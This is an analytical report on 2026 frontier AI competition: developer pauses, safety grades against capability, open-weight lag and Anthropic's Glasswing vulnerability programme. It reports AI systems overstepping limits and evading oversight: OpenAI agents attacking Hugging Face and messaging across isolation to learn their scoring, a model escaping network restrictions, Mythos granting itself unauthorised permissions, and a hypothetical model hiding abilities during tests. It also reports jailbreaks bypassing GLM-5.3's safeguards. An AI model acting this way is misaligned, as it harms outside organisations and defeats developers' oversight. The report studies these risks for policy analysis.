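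Anthropic's 2026 policy requires a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, but it requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

In the same policy, Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. The promise doesn't necessarily include delaying a model in the meantime. This helps good safeguards spread, but it doesn't cover those that would cost Anthropic much more than its rival, which are the ones competition is most likely to discourage.

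A clearer case of matching came in September 2026, when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

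OpenAI's promise fits a race to the top because the company made it openly in response to a rival's. However, it came from the company with the second-highest safety grade, and Musk posted his agreement without making a commitment. Even for the two leaders, the value of the promise depends on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish findings that a company dislikes.

### The pauses of 2026

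In August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare models for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and kept many research projects paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

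OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the extra computing this requires at roughly 20%. With a fixed number of chips, such a run would make about a sixth less progress in the same time. Unlike a two-week pause, this slowdown continues as long as the monitoring does.

In September one of OpenAI's models got around its network restrictions during training. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

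OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a continuing policy of safety cases, which require developers to present evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI accepts that such measures slow its releases.

Anthropic's delay came later, and Amodei announced it on 30 November in a second essay that also asked for more regulation (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

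Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay that describes the six-week pause in pretraining as a very substantial delay in such a close race. The pause would halve Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind. But Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale, so the immediate loss of revenue was probably small.

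Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, before its shares began trading on 19 November. The author accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This seems fair, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. The author also mentions a longer period of restraint, in which Amodei said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

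These delays show that leading developers can give up some time despite competition. They also fit Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a known advantage can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Leaders only a few months ahead have mostly delayed by weeks, with Mythos as the main exception.

### Other reasons to be careful

Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses better than rivals' good behaviour does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for urgency: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the August pause more than three weeks before Amodei's first essay. The September pause also followed an incident, in which OpenAI's own restrictions failed.

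OpenAI's framework may also have contributed to the pause. Since April 2025 it had required adequate safeguards during the development of any model rated Critical, and Astra was the first to receive that rating. If the rule did contribute, that is a point in favour of written frameworks. But OpenAI also decided to rewrite the framework in August, after the rule's first serious test.

Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. But Anthropic had found during the summer that its own models had breached real systems in tests, and this discovery probably made stricter security easier to justify inside the company.

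After an accident, commercial interest often favors safety too. A company whose models break into other firms' computers could lose customers, face lawsuits or worry investors. Anthropic also had reason to appear responsible because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the second essay came out, although index funds also had to buy them that day. If customers and investors now reward safety, developers would have taken some of these measures without any rival's example.

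There is less evidence that staff pressure caused the changes. Anthropic says its original framework led it to build better filters, so a written commitment can help employees who want more safety work. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their policies. Google DeepMind employees opposed military contracts, but the company continued to seek defence partnerships. Staff probably have most influence where managers already share some of their concerns.

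### Calls to slow down that depend on rivals

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that each call depended on other well-resourced companies, including some in China, stopping at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to act first, and none specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

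Later proposals still rely mainly on common rules. In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic had imposed on itself. On the same day, Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes OpenAI's plan, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The plan is partly meant to keep careful companies from being at a commercial disadvantage.

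A promise that is conditional on rivals can be sincere. A company may prefer that everyone slow down and still think that slowing down alone would only help a more careless rival. If all the companies made compatible promises and could verify each other's conduct, the promises could take effect. But if each company waits for the others to start, none of them acts, and a requirement that everyone join gives the least willing company a veto.

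The steps developers have taken on their own are therefore better evidence of how much they will sacrifice. So far these have been delays of days, weeks or a few months, and some expensive monitoring. No developer has accepted an indefinite pause that would let a rival take the lead.

### Whether the least careful firms moved

The best-documented pauses were by OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had the two highest safety grades from the Future of Life Institute. Those grades are the best available comparison of developers, although the Institute collected its evidence before the pauses of July to November. A race to the top would reduce the danger from careless developers much more if it also changed the companies with lower grades.

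Meta is the only company whose overall grade rose between December 2025 and July 2026, going from D to D+. It published a more detailed account of the risks it looks for, carried out more tests and expanded its bug bounty program to cover catastrophic risks. Reviewers also saw it starting to engage with the dangers of more advanced AI. Meta moved up in the ranking partly because xAI fell.

While adding detail to its framework, Meta weakened its pledge to pause and kept its danger thresholds undisclosed. The framework gives Meta's board no power to stop a deployment. Meta may have copied the leading developers' documents and tests without accepting much more constraint on its decisions.

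xAI went from a D to an F. It has a framework with danger thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to a decision about deployment, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay would matter more if xAI fixed these problems. Competition may have made xAI less careful, since it had fallen behind and lost many researchers, but the Institute's new indicators on current harms could also have lowered its grade.

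The other low-ranked companies show little sign of a race to the top either. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral still had no published framework almost three years after Anthropic published its first.

Disclosure improved somewhat. Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, told Axios that companies had at first shown little or no interest in its survey, but that more than half now answered it. Most of the lowest-ranked companies still did not answer it.

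Some of these firms may not see the leaders' practices as worth copying. Mistral told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need to its open-weight models, and that having a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. A company that thinks this way would need to see a benefit for its own customers, or face a binding rule, before it followed Anthropic's example.

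## Whether the most capable systems are in more careful hands

The companies with the lowest safety grades have changed little, but this may not matter much if they are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Building a dangerous system takes hundreds of millions of dollars, large numbers of chips and some of the world's best engineers. An organisation with all of these also has customers, shareholders and a reputation to protect, and governments watch it closely. A developer that ignored the danger would struggle to attract money and staff, or lose them after its first serious accident. Careless developers would therefore stay behind the frontier, where their mistakes would do limited damage.

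If this objection is right, no very careless developer can build a dangerous system, so the argument about the least careful developer fails.

### Why wealth and care might go together

Greater capability probably causes greater scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended on national security grounds within days of its public release in June 2026. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A government has little reason to impose such restrictions on a weak model. Popular products also attract lawsuits, and families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google.

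It is less certain that companies become more careful as they have more to lose. Z.ai is a partial test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the company was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July. Its safety grade slipped from D to D- between December and July. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed publishing the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave early access only to selected security partners. These steps show some care, though two weeks is a short delay for a release that nobody can undo.

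Developers also need less wealth to build capable systems than the objection assumes. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, yet CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is skill, since it has worked on its line of models longer than almost anyone in the industry. But according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment.

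A company can need far fewer chips to reach a level of capability that another company has already reached. The research institute Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much computing to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. It calls its estimate for Grok speculative, but even if that estimate were several times too high, Grok 4 would still have taken far more computing to train.

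The early concern for safety at the leading companies may be partly a coincidence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had founders who worried about advanced AI before there was much money in it. If other people had founded the leading companies, wealth alone might not have made those companies careful. A worried founder isn't enough to make a company careful either, since Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he started xAI.

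There is also a theoretical reason to expect more capable developers to be more careful, because in one of Armstrong and colleagues' race models a stronger team can win without cutting as many corners. That would be a reason to trust the leaders only while they were comfortably ahead.

### Nine developers compared

The table shows each company's safety score from the Future of Life Institute, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in late May.

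| Developer | Safety score | Model and release date | Capability score | Safety rank | Capability rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 156.2 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 159.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 156.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.1 | 4 | 4 |
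| Z.ai | 0.88 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 149.9 | 5 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Qwen 3.6 Max, April 2026 | 150.2 | 6 | 5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | 135.4 | 9 | 9 |

The rank correlation is 0.93, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Two unrelated rankings of nine companies would agree this closely about once in 2,700 times, so the pattern probably isn't due to chance.

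The correlation still proves little about cause. Most of it comes from the gap between the top four companies and the five below them. If the capability ranks of the bottom five were reversed, the correlation would still be 0.62. So the result doesn't depend much on the exact scores for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are for older models and probably understate what those companies could do by May. Among the top four alone, the correlation is only 0.4.

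The table also leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. If Mythos put Anthropic first in capability, the overall correlation would rise to 0.98.

A large company can afford staff who document its tests and answer questionnaires, so money may raise its safety grade more than it reduces the danger. Chinese companies also work under different rules and disclose less. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of wealth, country and disclosure.

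Meta is the clearest counterexample to the objection because, judging by the capability index, it was already close to the frontier despite a D+ for safety. Its safety score is half of Anthropic's, but its model scored only about one point lower on capability. Eight points correspond to about four months of progress in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, so Meta was roughly two weeks behind Anthropic's public model. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for all four leading companies overlap.

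Moonshot could weaken the pattern further. Its Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, above every model from the five lowest-graded companies in the table, but the Future of Life Institute didn't grade the company.

### How long followers take to catch up

Even a perfect correlation between capability and care would describe only one moment, because followers can later reach capabilities that first appeared at the frontier. The time a given follower takes to do so is called the capability lag. Testers usually estimate it by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases.

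Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, whose 32 steps it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and they have no active defenders.

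Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the institute's research, has more recent figures. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
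| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2 only) | General | 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, compared with 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| CAISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2 only) | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 (GLM-5.3) | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These estimates show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shortened, but Epoch AI's latest figure is at the long end of AISI's range. The estimated lag depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the date.

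Models that trail the frontier tend to look stronger on public tests than on private ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. The test being private may not fully explain the wider gap, because both models answered nearly all the science questions, which left little room for a gap there. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private test.

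The average lag of four months may therefore be closer to seven or eight for some of the abilities that matter. Either lag is short compared with how long a dangerous capability stays dangerous. A developer five months behind would have the capability for 55 of the first 60 months after it appeared, and one seven months behind would have it for 53.

The objection holds only while followers remain below the dangerous level of capability. It could hold for much longer if defences improved quickly enough to raise that level, or if the first very powerful system gave its owner a lasting advantage. Otherwise, the careless developers eventually reach the same capability as the careful ones.

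### GLM-5.2 and its successor

GLM-5.2 is a good test of the objection because it came from a company with a D- and anyone could download it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, which found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks SaferAI gave it, and none of the dual-use biology tasks, whose results could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

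CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with openly malicious hacking, even when CAISI added publicly available jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. Refusing only when users admit to bad intentions gives little protection against users who lie. SaferAI's tasks may have been more like these ten, which would explain why the two evaluations seem to disagree.

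GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured how much detail the answers contained, not whether they were correct, so the result is better evidence of how strong Z.ai's safeguards are than of how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 also resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. Z.ai had clearly done some safety work, and calling it "least careful" would be unfair on this evidence. But users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so this work makes little difference to a determined attacker.

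GLM-5.2's weaknesses gave some protection. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, put its hacking ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 but found it less reliable. The model made credible progress on open-ended research tasks but completed none. On a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, CAISI gave it a score of 21.4, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. For the most advanced kind of hacking, the objection was still fairly accurate in mid-2026.

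A joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 that July was also reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

GLM-5.3 came out the following month. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, found that the model was strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could do this about five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and none of them worked against Claude models with safeguards on.

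*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, in the same research, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on the Chrome tasks and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open-weight models as dangerous. The lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI reported would place GLM-5.3 at the level of models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, so it may have matched Mythos on one test without matching it in general. But an attacker doesn't need the best model to exploit Firefox users. Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

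None of this is a catastrophe, and software companies can fix many of the flaws. In July, Moonshot's model didn't achieve the most severe outcome on any of the Chrome tasks, but GLM-5.3, released in August, came close to Mythos on them in Anthropic's tests. The testers and methods differed, so the jump may be smaller than it looks. Still, a follower can cross a particular threshold more suddenly than its average lag would suggest.

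### When the more careful developer is the greater danger

In 2026, the best-known cases of AI models breaking into other organisations' systems during testing involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest safety grades. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR investigated the attack independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test would score them.

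Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may well be right, but OpenAI's closed model had already attacked an outside company by then. No comparable incident involving a Z.ai model was publicly known.

This doesn't show that Z.ai is safer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, and a company with weaker monitoring might not notice one. OpenAI and Anthropic also test dangerous abilities more thoroughly than most developers, so more of their tests can go wrong. A developer that never tests whether its model can hack avoids the risk of the model escaping during such a test, but its users may then be the first to discover the ability.

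Leading companies also have versions of their models that are more dangerous than the ones they sell. CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions with their separate safety filters switched off. Testers need such versions to measure what a model can do, so even a very careful developer has to handle a model without all its safeguards.

The greater danger may therefore shift between the leader and the follower within months of each advance. Suppose two developers each make ten deployments a month. The leader's deployments go seriously wrong one time in 10,000, and the follower's one time in 500. With a new capability, the chance that such a failure becomes a catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 10%, and the follower gets that capability five months after the leader.

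| Period after the leader gains the capability | Leader's risk of causing a catastrophe | Follower's risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First five months | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| First year | 0.12% | 1.4% |

During the first five months, the leader accounts for about five-sixths of the risk, although it is twenty times as careful. Over the whole year, the follower accounts for more than nine-tenths.

If frontier capabilities keep advancing, the leader will always have some that the follower lacks, and the most dangerous of these may matter more than everything the follower has caught up on. The number of deployments also matters. If the leader made ten times as many deployments as the follower, the two developers would contribute almost equally to the risk over the first year. The leading companies probably use their own models on a much larger scale than most of their followers do, though nobody can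 count the deployments of an open-weight model.

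## Whether a careful leader can limit the damage from a careless follower

A follower that reaches a dangerous capability five months after the leader is less of a threat if someone has used those months to prepare. The leader could use its system to find the software flaws that a rival's system would later exploit, so that others can fix them first. Protection would then depend partly on the best developer's effort, as under the best-shot rule, and the worst developer would matter less. This defensive-lead argument is the second main objection to the claim that the least careful developer sets the overall risk.

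Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, describes the problem facing a developer close to building very powerful AI. Moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may let somebody less cautious get there first. Even if the developer's own system is powerful and safe, other people may be building dangerous ones. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield, where anyone who hurries can set off a mine. A developer that gets across safely is still in danger from mines that others step on, so it has to use its lead.

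Alexander's *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI* summarises a 2023 talk in which Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, sorted the possible protections into three kinds:

- safety knowledge, such as reliable tests for dangerous capabilities and development methods that dependably produce safe systems;
- defences, such as countermeasures against hacking, monitoring for early signs of harm, and dependable ways to shut a system down;
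- constraints, such as mandatory safety practices, emergency orders, and limits on who can obtain AI chips.

A careless follower may ignore the leader's safety knowledge, and constraints restrict it only if governments impose them in time. Many defences work whether or not the follower cooperates, so the defensive-lead argument relies mainly on them. Garfinkel expects the risk from AI to peak and then fall as protections catch up. The shorter the delay between a danger and the protection against it, the lower the peak and the sooner the risk falls.

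### How long the world is exposed

The repair time is how long it takes to put defences in place, counted from when the leader gains the capability. The world is exposed to the follower for

repair time − capability lag

or not at all if the lag is longer. With a lag of four months and a repair time of six, the exposure lasts two months. The table varies both.

| Repair time | Lag of 2 months | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
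| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1 month | None | None |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 22 months | 20 months | 17 months |

As long as there is any exposure, repairing a month faster reduces it as much as staying a month further ahead. A leader that waits two months before giving defenders access adds two months to the repair time, which would double the exposure in the first example.

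In the earlier example, a follower that catches up after five months has a 1.4% risk of causing a catastrophe over the first year. If defences that stop every such failure are ready after six months, that risk falls to 0.2%.

Real defences arrive gradually. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, a quarter are still open after four months, and an attacker may need only one. New dangers also keep arriving. If the leader gains a new dangerous capability every six months and each one leaves two months of exposure, the world is exposed a third of the time.

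The relevant lag is between the leader and the first dangerous actor to get the capability, who may get it well before the typical follower does. There is no lag if that actor steals the leader's model on its first day.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

The largest trial of this argument so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could secure important software before similar models spread.

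The model found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It gives no total of how many they had fixed, but some partners clearly moved quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

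Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the early counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones. The counts cover flaws of every severity, including some found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
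| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, and most were still unpatched. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while the number reported grew by about 650 a month. At 100 a month, clearing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, even if no more were reported.

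The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches and sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and confirmed six as low severity. But false reports also take time to check, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

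*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register, 15 of them added since September. It also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. However, we would also expect few attacks if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

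Companies that fix their own code seem to do much better than volunteers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November update, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Other AI tools besides Mythos probably found many of these flaws.

### How soon others caught up

Anthropic led OpenAI only briefly. In April, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos was still ahead in some respects, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in May it became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that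 by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 in a simulated attack on a company network.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the prominent security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objects that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's data. If he is right about the other models, other companies' customers could already have found many of the same flaws in April, and the restriction gained less time than Anthropic claimed. AISI's simulations don't settle this, because they tested breaking into a network, which is a different task from finding new flaws in code.

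OpenAI is relatively careful, so its quick arrival mattered less than that of Z.ai, which has a low safety grade. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out in August, four to five months after the Mythos announcement, and came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's Chrome tests. Judging by the counts for May and November, maintainers had probably patched only about a tenth of the reported open-source flaws by then. The lead was long enough for Mozilla to make hundreds of repairs, but far too short for much of the software that volunteers maintain. It offered no protection against the enthusiasts who reportedly used Mythos from its first day.

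### After the patch

One developer can find flaws for everyone, but each program's owners have to fix them and users have to install the fixes. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance warns that every patch gives attackers "a complete blueprint" for an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could use patches to build attacks for six releases of Firefox.

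The delay is longer when one company's product contains another's code. TecnoAndroid's *Eclypsium, le falle più sfruttate arrivano da software di terzi* describes two flaws in PHP, a programming language, that attackers used to take over firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks and Check Point. On 20 November, fixes were still missing or incomplete for affected products from seven other manufacturers, including Siemens and HP. Palo Alto Networks was a founding partner of Glasswing, so early access to the best model doesn't protect a company from every flaw in the outside code its products contain.

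Some developers are now repairing flaws faster. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen other researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already identified, so an unpatched flaw is unlikely to stay secret. Hackaday reports that the team will release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

Defenders can also use the follower's model, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a reply that attackers adapt faster, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

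### Where a lead helps least

Some software has no one left to repair it. By November, maintainers hadn't responded to 29% of Anthropic's reports. Many of them may be overworked, but if a program has been abandoned, it won't be patched however long the lead is. Its users can replace it or protect the network around it. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings and requiring more than a password to log in.

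Stronger networks may not stay secure for long either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with better security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. Defences built against April's models may therefore be inadequate by December.

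Biological attacks are harder still to defend against because, as Gleave points out, people are much harder to patch than software. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December, which was exceptionally fast. If a follower were four months behind the leader, a vaccine that took eleven months would leave people exposed for seven months, plus the time needed to vaccinate them. The leader can't start on a specific vaccine early, because it doesn't know which pathogen an attacker will choose. It could help with general precautions, such as better air filtration and stockpiles of masks, but somebody still has to build and pay for them.

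A lead may not help against an AI system that acts against its own developer. Garfinkel describes a scenario in which a leading company believes it has trained the dangerous abilities out of a new system, but the system has learned to hide them during tests. The company deploys many copies with full internet access, and by the time anyone notices the harm, the copies are hard to find or shut down. The danger in this scenario starts with the leader, so its lead gives no time to prepare.

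Using such a system for defence could make this worse, because it would need access to important code and networks. IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026) mentions an early case in which Mythos gave itself unauthorised permissions and designed the code to disable itself after running. A leader therefore has to check its own system before using it to protect others, which takes up some of its lead.

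### Whether this justifies racing

If a longer lead means less exposure, a developer that considers itself careful has a reason to hurry. In the example with a five-month lag and a six-month repair time, one more month of lead would end the exposure and remove 0.2 percentage points of risk. The leader's own risk in that example is 0.06% over the six months before the defences are ready. If it gained the extra month by skipping tests and this doubled its own risk, the total would still fall. If its own risk rose fivefold, to 0.3%, the total would rise. So racing for the sake of defence can reduce the total risk, but only if the leader adds little risk of its own, and a developer in a hurry is in a poor position to judge that.

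Hurrying may not lengthen the lead. Followers learn from the leader's published work and train on its models' outputs, so they may reach the same capabilities sooner if the leader does. If the lag stays at four months, a faster leader only brings the same exposure forward and leaves the world less time to prepare. Rivals may also respond to a faster leader by cutting their own safety work.

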